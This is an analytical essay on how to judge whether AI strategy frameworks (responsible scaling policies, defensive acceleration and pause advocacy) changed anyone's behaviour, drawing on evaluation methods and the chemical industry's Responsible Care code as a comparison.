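# Judging whether AI strategy frameworks have worked: responsible scaling, defensive acceleration and pause advocacy

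## Three strategies and what each promised to change

An AI strategy framework is a named, public proposal for handling advanced AI, which its backers want other people to act on. Three have gained organised followings since 2023. Backers of responsible scaling want AI companies to tie their safeguards to what their models can do. Backers of defensive acceleration want engineers and funders to speed up protective technology ahead of technology that helps attackers. Pause advocates want companies or governments to halt, or at least slow, development of the most capable models.

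People in all three camps have reported progress, but it is harder to establish whether the camps changed how any company, government or funder behaved. That assessment starts with what each strategy's backers asked for in 2023.

### What the backers asked for

Pause advocacy came first. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules with outside experts. In parallel, they would help policymakers set up regulators, audits, liability for harm and tracking of large computing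 clusters. Groups with bigger demands followed. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and according to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to continue it safely and under democratic control.

Responsible scaling arrived six months after the letter. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, put its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September. METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities and had advised Anthropic. It published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week later. METR defines an RSP as a developer's statement of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further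 would be too dangerous. Anthropic built its version around AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. More capable models need stricter safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards fell behind. In its launch announcement (2023), the company hoped that rivals would adopt the same standard and start a "race to the top" on safety.

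Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and later joined Anthropic, listed three goals for them in February 2026. The first was to press companies to build safeguards in time, because falling short of a public standard is embarrassing. The second was to serve as a testbed for regulation, so that lawmakers could draw on practices companies had already tried. The third was to build a shared understanding of which AI risks are real and what reduces them. Karnofsky added that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The first two goals are easy to find in the 2023 texts, but the third is not. METR wrote that RSPs should appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, which is similar to the third goal but not the same.

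Defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, began with *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay dated 27 November by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin accepted that technology has done enormous good but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He wanted builders to favour tools that make defence easier than attack and that do not concentrate power. He named four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security, and what he called info-defence, such as tools for spotting false claims. He expected fewer deaths and freer governments to follow, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay decentralised. He also thought this message would be better received than shouting "pause AI", since it gives developers something to do.

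Buterin's essay is harder to score than the six-month letter. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wrote two days later in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that the essay articulates "a broad stance toward technology", and a stance has no deadline. Buterin was more specific in places. For instance, he described a world in which people everywhere could have a vaccine within a month of an outbreak, and he thought a medium amount of money could bring it about, but he didn't say how much or by when.

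### From steps to results

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which backers expect a framework to produce the result they want. In PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, volunteers protest, write to politicians and inform the public. Politicians then understand the danger and feel responsible for it. A few countries open treaty talks, perhaps at a summit, and others join. PauseAI also sees a shortcut, because a halt at any one of three companies would stop the whole industry. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for training large models, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes machines that TSMC depends on.

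Once someone has written down a strategy's steps, an evaluator can look for the one that is blocking progress. PauseAI says that expert concern and public support already exist, and that the obstacles are competition between companies and between countries, and a lack of urgency. If this is right, another poll in favour of slowing AI down is weak evidence that the campaign is working, because the public already supported it. A government proposing treaty negotiations would be much stronger evidence.

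Two and a half years after launching its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) set out the policy's intended chain of effects. The policy would force the company's staff to treat safeguards as a condition of releasing a model, and other companies would copy it. Evidence gathered as models became dangerously capable would persuade companies and governments to act together, and governments would then help with protections that no single company could manage. The defensive acceleration (d/acc) chain is shorter and looser. Readers would build or fund different things, and the world would become harder to attack.

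Judging each link requires asking what would have happened without the framework. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (RSP), for example, assigned the company's models at the time to ASL-2. The release safeguards at that level overlapped heavily with promises that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic would probably have kept those promises without an RSP, so the policy can be credited mainly with what it added to them, especially the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

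The same question of what would have happened otherwise weakens some of the evidence in Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a review of the idea's first year. Buterin counted among the signs of progress Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Both were already running when he praised them in the original essay, so their later success may show that he judges technology well, but not that d/acc changed anything. Evaluators have formal methods for testing claims of impact without a control group, but they all begin with this question.

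Evaluators also distinguish three kinds of result. An output is something the backers produce or collect, such as a document, signature, meeting or citation. An outcome is a change in what companies, governments or funders do. Impact is a change in the harm or risk the framework was meant to reduce.

| Framework | Output | Possible outcome | Hoped-for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling | Anthropic's written policy | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 | Fewer attackers get a model's help with biological or chemical weapons |
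| Defensive acceleration | A day of d/acc talks in November 2024 | An investor in start-ups opens a "def/acc" programme | An outbreak infects fewer people |
| Pause advocacy | 31,810 signatures on the open letter | The EU strengthens its draft AI law | A lower chance that people lose control of a powerful AI system |

The middle entries are only candidates, because in each case somebody acted, but it is an open question whether the framework had much to do with it. The programme belongs to Entrepreneur First, which backs new founders, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, promoted it to listeners of its interview with Buterin. The EU example comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in it.

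Some results don't fit neatly into one column. A second AI company publishing a safety policy is a change in conduct of a sort, but the policy is still a document. A firmer outcome is staff running a test, paying for a safeguard or holding back a model they would otherwise have released.

Backers tend to make the opposite mistake, treating outputs as success. A one-day d/acc summit at Devcon (2024), the conference for Ethereum developers, covered topics from biological defence to cryptography. Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields took a real interest in each other's work, and wrote that this "alone shows the value of the idea". Their interest shows that the idea can bring the right people together. That is useful, but nobody is safer until some of them build something they would not otherwise have built.

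### Goals that move after the fact

The six months covered by the Future of Life Institute's letter ended in September 2023 without a pause. The institute's press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed the stronger EU draft, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public worry. The letter failed to bring about the pause its signatories had requested. It did very well at starting a conversation, but that measure of success appeared only after it was clear that no pause had happened.

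An evaluator should take the goal from the launch documents and fix it before looking at results. Otherwise almost any campaign can be judged a success, because something its backers like will have happened since the launch. Fixing the goal can also help the backers. The signatories asked for new regulation as well as a pause, so the EU's changes are relevant to one of the letter's original aims and should be considered. But the letter may not have caused them, because the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, almost two years before the letter.

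What responsible scaling promised is less clear, because Karnofsky's statement that a voluntary pause was never a core goal is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said at the time. In 2023 the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Evan Hubinger, an early supporter, made the case for responsible scaling to other safety researchers in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

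A promise to stop if safeguards fall behind is different from a campaign to bring about a stop, and the launch texts partly support Karnofsky on this point. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might, in some scenarios, keep scaling if competitors' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Nobody at METR or Anthropic promised an industry-wide pause, so its absence is not a failure of responsible scaling. It is fair to judge responsible scaling by the conditional promise, which Anthropic dropped as a unilateral commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

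A launch document may have changed since it was published. METR's page now includes a statement that RSPs are no substitute for regulation, but METR edited the paragraph containing it on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because readers worried that the organisation would seem to be offering RSPs as a substitute. METR disclosed the edit and kept a link to the original version, which is worth checking before quoting the paragraph as the founding aim.

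Buterin's goals also changed. In January 2025 he conceded that his first essay had offered no strategy for slowing dangerous AI beyond vague appeals not to build it. He now supported legal liability for harm caused by AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. This is a sensible response to criticism, but it makes it harder to decide which strategy deserves credit for a later policy. If governments built the means to make such a cut, supporters of d/acc could cite the 2025 essay, but pause advocates would have the better claim based on the launch documents, because they had wanted a government moratorium since March 2023.

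People who sign an open letter may also have different goals from its organisers. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers warned that their answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. A person who signed in 2023 endorsed a six-month pause on training AI systems above a given level of capability, so their signature can't be counted as support for the prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that the institute called for in 2025.

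### An awkward time to look

By December 2026 all three frameworks are between three and four years old, long enough to have produced many documents. The open letter calling for a pause had more than 30,000 signatures after six months and later showed 31,810. At least 94 per cent of them therefore came in the first half-year, so the total almost entirely reflects support in 2023.

Company policies also came early. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months, and by Anthropic's account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks on about that schedule. State laws on such frameworks, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, took two years or more. Treaties take even longer. PauseAI cites as a precedent the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Chemists published their warning in 1974, and governments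 signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A check after three years is therefore biased toward a strategy whose first products are documents and against one that needs an international agreement.

A strategy's effects may not become visible by any set date. If no biological attack occurs, a filter on an AI model may have stopped one, or nobody may have been planning one. Anthropic has had trouble establishing even how large a risk its safeguards are meant to reduce. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants would provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready.

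Funders and governments may have to choose between these strategies while most of the evidence is still about outputs and a few disputed outcomes. The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers who thought human-level AI might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. If they were anywhere near right, waiting for better evidence could mean choosing too late.

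## How evaluators test a claim of influence without a control group

The effect of a framework is the result people observe minus the result they would have observed without it. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes the same subtraction for a person or organisation, as the value of the world minus the value of the world without that agent. Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes, because only one of them can happen. If a company publishes a safety framework in 2023, nobody can observe the same company in 2023 without one.

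Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the framework. More records about the company don't reveal it, because they all come from the world in which the framework exists. Evaluators have to estimate it, and good estimates require many similar cases, which AI policy rarely provides.

### Comparison groups and trends

Medical researchers assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random, so the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened to the other patients without the drug. Evaluators can't assign AI frameworks to governments at random, so their best substitute is to compare adopters with similar companies or countries that never adopted one. Researchers did this for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code, by comparing members with non-members. But the joiners may have been different from the start. A careful company may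 be more likely to sign a code and also less likely to have accidents. Carefulness would then be a confounder, a factor that could have caused both the adoption of the framework and the change credited to it.

Evaluators have only a handful of AI companies to compare, and Anthropic wanted its rivals to copy its policy. If they did, they can no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without responsible scaling. An evaluator who compared Anthropic with OpenAI would find little difference and might conclude that the framework was weak, even though the difference was small because OpenAI had copied it.

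Without a comparison group, an evaluator can extend the earlier trend and check whether outcomes departed from it after the framework or campaign began. This works if little else changed at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, so if politicians talked more about AI that spring, the cause may have been the letter, the new model or both.

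Political scientists who study lobbying sometimes compare what a group wanted with what it got. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls this preference attainment. This method can detect influence that lobbyists exerted in private. However, a group may get what it wanted because the public wanted the same thing, and a group that lost may still have prevented something worse.

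The method can also understate the influence of groups with extreme demands. In one variant, the researcher compares actors in pairs and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the final decision. When its inventors applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States came out as substantially less influential than the EU or Japan. Dür suspects this is because the method measures how close an actor was to the result rather than how far it moved the result. It would understate the influence of pause advocates for the same reason. If they moved a government from no rules to strict testing, their effect would be large, but the result would still be far from the worldwide halt they wanted.

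### Contribution analysis

Attribution means saying how much of a change a given cause produced. John Mayne's *Contribution analysis* (2008) proposes a weaker claim, contribution, for cases where an experiment isn't practical. To claim contribution is to say that the cause helped produce the change. BetterEvaluation's *Making causal claims* summarises Mayne's more exact version, in which a programme contributed if it was a necessary part of a set of causes that together were enough to produce the result.

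An invented case will help here. An AI company finishes a model, then holds it back for two months while engineers build a filter against requests for help with biological weapons. Backers of responsible scaling say the company's safety framework caused the delay. But there are other possible reasons. The company's lawyers may have feared a lawsuit, or the company may have been short of chips to run the model and used the time to build a filter. Mayne's six steps would go roughly as follows:

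1. Set out the causal question. Did the framework help to cause the delay?
2. Write down the theory of change, its risks and the rival explanations. Here, testers find a dangerous ability, the framework calls for a filter, and managers postpone the launch.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists on each step.
4. Assemble a contribution story and look for its weak points.
5. Seek more evidence on those points.
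6. Revise the story.

The steps in BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* form a loop, so an evaluator who finds new evidence can go back and rewrite both the theory of change and the contribution story.

The most useful part of contribution analysis is writing down rival explanations early, before anyone is attached to an answer. But its six steps don't settle how much any piece of evidence should count, and a determined author can tell a plausible contribution story about almost any programme. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges that practice now varies so much that people are unsure which claims the method supports and how to judge its quality. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, recommend contribution analysis as a starting point and add stricter tests from process tracing.

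### Four tests for a single case

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that should exist if each rival explanation were true. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story. It distinguishes four tests by whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly supports a claim of influence but can't confirm it, and its absence doesn't rule the claim out. Suppose the company's head of safety spoke at a conference on safety frameworks a month before the delay. The talk is slightly more likely if the framework contributed to the delay, but heads of safety speak at conferences anyway.

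A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true, so a claim that fails the test can be ruled out. If the framework caused the delay, managers must have postponed the launch after the testers reported a dangerous ability. The claim fails if their calendar shows that they moved the date before testing began. If the report came first, the claim is still possible but isn't proved, because the delay could have come from lawyers who read the same report and worried about lawsuits. In a real case, the claim that the pause letter led the European Commission to propose its AI law fails a hoop test because the proposal came before the letter.

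Smoking-gun evidence is enough to confirm a claim, but its absence does not refute the claim. An email in which the launch manager tells engineers that everything else is ready, but that the framework forbids release without the filter, would be close to proof. Not finding such an email would weaken the claim only a little, since the managers may have decided this in a meeting.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Suppose only one officer can block a launch, and the company's software requires a reason for each block. An entry citing the framework's rule would confirm the claim that the framework influenced the decision, while an entry citing only a shortage of chips would rule it out. Single clues this strong are rare in social science, so researchers usually have to combine several. In the Holmes story, hoop tests eliminate two human suspects in a horse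 trainer's death, and weaker clues then point to the remaining suspect, the horse.

How an evaluator should label a clue depends on what the evaluator assumes. If the officer enters "safety framework" whenever a launch slips, because it looks better than "not enough chips", the entry is only a straw in the wind. Collier makes the same point about a surgical knife found with the dead trainer. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such a knife is extremely unusual, but it may be a coincidence if such a knife is only somewhat unusual.

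Process tracing also depends on records and memories, which can mislead. Dür warns that lobbyists tend to claim impact while decision-makers insist that nobody influenced them. Private meetings leave gaps in the evidence, and a strict evaluator may conclude from those gaps that no influence occurred. A decision-maker may also give way before anyone applies pressure, as the European Commission probably does when it anticipates how farm lobbies will react to a reform. An AI company could likewise drop a plan because its managers expect a protest, and the protesters would have no evidence of their influence. Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and suggests using both.

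### Putting numbers on the clues

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a degree of belief given new evidence. An evaluator starts with a prior, the probability they give the claim before seeing the evidence. They then estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

An evaluator might begin with a 30 per cent belief that the framework mattered to the delayed launch, then find an internal memo in which managers discuss the framework's rule on filters. The evaluator thinks the chance of finding such a memo is 60 per cent if the framework mattered and 20 per cent if it didn't. Among 100 companies in this position, the framework would have mattered at 30, and 18 of those would have the memo. Of the 70 where it didn't matter, 14 would have the memo. The framework therefore mattered at 18 of the 32 companies with a memo, so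 the evaluator's belief rises from 30 to about 56 per cent.

Now suppose the evaluator has only a press release in which the company credits the framework. A company might well publish this whether or not the framework mattered, because it makes the delay look responsible. If the probability of a release is 0.9 where the framework mattered and 0.7 where it didn't, releases appear at 27 of the 30 companies in the first group and 49 of the 70 in the second. The evaluator's belief that the framework mattered rises only from 30 per cent to 27 out of 76, or about 36 per cent. The press release is more likely than the memo to exist if the claim is true, but it is much weaker evidence because it is also likely to exist if the claim is false. This matters for AI policy because most of what outsiders can read is closer to a press release than to an internal memo.

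*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) gives estimates for a similar case, in which one organisation's report may have influenced another's strategy. The table starts from an even chance that it did. The final column is calculated from Befani's estimates using the same rule.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
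|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Large passages of text match | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| The organisation shared confidential drafts | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Broad agreement is a hoop test. Finding it adds little support, since many organisations may hold the same view, but its absence nearly rules the claim out. Matching text is a smoking gun. Befani treats the shared drafts as a straw in the wind, but on these numbers they are fairly strong evidence for a test of that kind, which suggests the four tests are better thought of as points on a scale.

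Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. By Befani's arithmetic, six clues that are each only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raise the claim's probability from 50 to 92 per cent. But if six officials sat on the same working group and agreed on an account of what happened, their interviews may provide little more evidence than one would. In AI policy, the staff of companies, campaigns and government bodies often know each other, so an evaluator should check where each person's account came from before counting it separately.

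The probabilities are judgements. If the memo would turn up with probability 0.4 even when the framework didn't matter, confidence in the framework's influence after finding it is 39 per cent instead of 56. Befani is most suspicious of low estimates of this false-alarm probability, because people who want a claim to be true tend to forget other ways the evidence could have arisen. They also tend to look for smoking guns and avoid hoop tests that their favoured theory might fail. Writing the numbers down doesn't remove these biases, but it lets critics see which estimate to dispute.

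A 56 per cent belief that the framework mattered is an estimate of how likely it is to have had any influence, not of its share of the credit. The same figure could apply whether the framework was decisive or only tipped a close decision. Befani and Mayne say their procedure is for increasing confidence that there was an impact, not for measuring it.

### When two campaigns share the credit

Suppose two campaigns press a government to require safety tests before companies release AI models, and the government agrees. The usual way to assign credit is "but for" reasoning, in which a campaign gets credit for whatever would not have happened without its work.

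If both campaigns were necessary, the law would have failed if either one had been missing. Each therefore gets full credit, and their combined credit is twice the law's value. If either campaign alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time, so "but for" reasoning gives neither of them credit.

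Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Imagine the campaigns arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then average over every possible order. If v stands for the value that a group of campaigns would produce by itself, campaign A's share is:

½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

The law has a value of 1 in this calculation. If both campaigns were necessary, campaign A adds 0 when it arrives first and 1 when it arrives second, so its share is the average, a half. If either campaign was enough, A adds 1 when it arrives first and 0 when it arrives second, which also averages to a half. Campaign B gets the other half in both cases.

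The rule depends on four assumptions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who play the same part get the same share, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each. Sempere points out that only one formula satisfies all four. The assumptions look reasonable, and "but for" credit violates the requirement that shares add up to the total.

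Critics still find the result arbitrary, partly because it depends on how the evaluator counts the contributors. If both campaigns were necessary and one splits into two essential organisations, each of the three organisations gets a third. The campaign that didn't split loses part of its half share even though it did nothing differently. Sempere shows the same effect in an invented case where a charity sends reminders to parents in an Indian state and 500,000 more people get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten essential agencies.

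Another complaint is that following the rule can lead to bad decisions about what to do next. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund projects worth 10 each. If one donor has already paid into the joint project, the other does more good by completing it, which yields 15 instead of 10. But the second donor's Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so a donor who maximises that share will fund the separate project. Defenders of the rule reply that a payment already made should count as a fixed part of the situation. This gives the right answer, but the evaluator then has to judge what is fixed, and much of the rule's appeal was that nobody's actions had to be treated that way.

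Calculating the Shapley value also requires *more* knowledge of what would have happened in other circumstances. An evaluator must estimate the outcome with neither campaign, with only A and with only B. The Shapley value gives each campaign half the credit whether both were necessary or either was enough, but a funder should act differently in the two situations. If both were necessary, a funder who drops either one loses the law, whereas if either was enough, the funder could have saved the cost of one of them. For judging AI frameworks, it is therefore more useful to say which situation probably held than to divide the credit equally.

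It also matters when the change would otherwise have come. Suppose a government requires safety tests from January 2027 and, without the campaign, would have required them from September. The campaign produced eight months of testing, even though the law would have happened anyway. An evaluator who asks only whether the law would exist without the campaign would give the campaign full credit in June and none in December. It would be better to report the eight months in both cases. The value of those months depends on what companies release during them. The early start may prevent nothing if no dangerous model is due before September, but it may account for most of the law's value if a company is about to release one in March.

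### Judging the advocates instead

Some experts think politics is too unpredictable for this approach. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), compares two long and expensive American campaigns with similar strategies. Health-care reformers got their law in 2010, while climate campaigners spent more than a decade on a plan to limit carbon emissions, and it never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

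They also pointed out that opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everybody did it, so a tactic that worked once may not work again. Causes can stall for decades and then advance suddenly, so two years without progress are hard to interpret. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared political change to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because advocates need to be prepared but mostly have to wait for the right moment.

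Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy. A good organisation notices when politics is shifting, understands its opponents and changes tactics when the old ones stop working. Funders should back a range of organisations, expect many failures and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. To find out who is influential, they should stay in close contact with people in the field and learn whom those people trust and whom policymakers take seriously.

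Marc Holley and two colleagues, writing for the Walton Family Foundation in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, disagreed. Their foundation has advocacy groups agree in advance on who will change what, by when and by how much, which makes it harder to change the goal afterwards. Their evidence of success is less convincing. They had helped to fund a report on how American schools evaluate teachers, and when the education secretary cited it in a speech, they took this as "clear and objective evidence" of impact. But a politician who already wants a reform has good reason to cite a report that supports it, so the speech, like the company's press release, is weak evidence of influence.

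Judging advocates can reward reputation. Dür notes that surveys of who has influence measure perceptions, which may simply repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. Teles and Schmitt admit that rivals may rate each other too harshly and friends too generously, and that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. They still believe that people in a field form reasonably accurate views of one another. Those views are harder to rely on in AI policy, because the field is young and many of the people a funder would ask have worked together, as Karnofsky and METR's staff did on responsible scaling.

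Teles and Schmitt mostly advise funders on whom to support next, and their argument is strong on that question. It is less of an obstacle to explaining past events. Luck may decide whether a campaign gets its chance, but if a company delayed a model, its managers had reasons, and some of those reasons may be in their emails.

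## The chemical industry's safety code, measured against non-members

Evaluators can compare chemical companies that adopted Responsible Care, an older voluntary safety code, with companies that did not. American companies adopted the code after gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans already thought poorly of chemical companies, and most did not distinguish one from another. Members of the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified the code in October 1989, and the association made it a condition of membership.

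The association wanted members to improve their environmental and safety record, and expected public opinion of the industry to improve as a result. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe a code of more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. Companies had to set up procedures and employ certain specialists, but chose their own targets. The pollution rules required continuing reductions but set no minimum size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

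### Members improved no faster

King and Lenox could test the code because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners have signed the code. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected these reports in its Toxics Release Inventory since 1987. King and Lenox used the first ten years of reports, from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large, and members owned about a third of the plants.

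Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill triggers emergency action under federal rules. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit. They scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level, then averaged the scores of each company's plants.

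From the start, members were larger and better known than non-members (King and Lenox asked business students which names they recognised), and they worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Their plants also polluted more than was typical for their size and branch. King and Lenox allowed for these differences and found that members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' after 1990. The gap was small, about 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8.

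King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies, including unmeasured ones. The gap was no longer statistically significant. But most companies never joined or left during the period, so this comparison depended on the few that did. They were fairly confident that the code had not sped up members' improvement, but cautious about saying that the code had slowed it.

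The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the code would have looked like a success without data on non-members. King and Lenox estimate that non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points after the code began, while members' grew by only about 2 points.

### Correcting for who joins

Comparing members with non-members can overstate a code's effect if careful companies are more likely to join, or understate it if companies join because they expect trouble cutting their pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove both biases using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

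The paper uses instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to spend that money anyway, joining a code that calls for less pollution costs it less, and if it joins, all its plants become members. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If membership works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such push to join. Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, when membership brought lobbying and publicity but no environmental duties.

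Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so the estimated effect of membership was equivalent to losing between three and four years of average reductions.

A simple comparison of trends would have led to the opposite conclusion. In the earlier version's data, members' air pollution per worker fell by 11.8 per cent a year and non-members' by only 2.6 per cent. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that, with membership held constant, dirtier companies tend to improve faster.

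The 15.9 per cent estimate is less certain than it looks. In the earlier version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per worker, the average difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 2 per cent less pollution to 12 per cent more. The method also fails if engineers at a company such as Dow apply in Louisiana what they learn in New Jersey. Statistical checks found no sign of this but can't rule it out. Two teams using different methods found no reduction in members' pollution, so that conclusion is fairly secure. The evidence that membership increased pollution is weaker.

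### Accidents and outside certification

The code looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which compares members with non-members that were about equally likely to join, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the data contained only 304 accidents, and the main result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Before the correction for who joined, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, so the favourable result depends heavily on that correction.

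A code could plausibly reduce accidents but not emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety depends largely on managers' attention, and that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and companies may gain little from it because the law did not regulate some of the chemicals. The association had promised progress on both, so an evaluator who looked only at emissions would have missed the reduction in accidents, which may be the code's main achievement.

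By 2002 the association was changing the programme. Terry Yosie, its vice president for Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the association was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Yosie also noted that a world summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised the code, but that recognition is an output and has no bearing on factory emissions. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that gave his work with Lenox a direct role in the reforms, which he thought were having a good effect.

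Later studies do not support his optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed after certification became compulsory for members, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

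A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado contains a likely explanation. Auditors check that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they don't require any particular level of emissions, so a heavy polluter with well-run procedures can pass. The draft also reports that government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original code by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so much of what auditors could have enforced was already law.

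### Cover for weak performers

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. After an accident, a company with a poor record can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks its emissions or threatens to expel it, it can have this protection without changing its factories. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, separates adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join, from moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once they are members.

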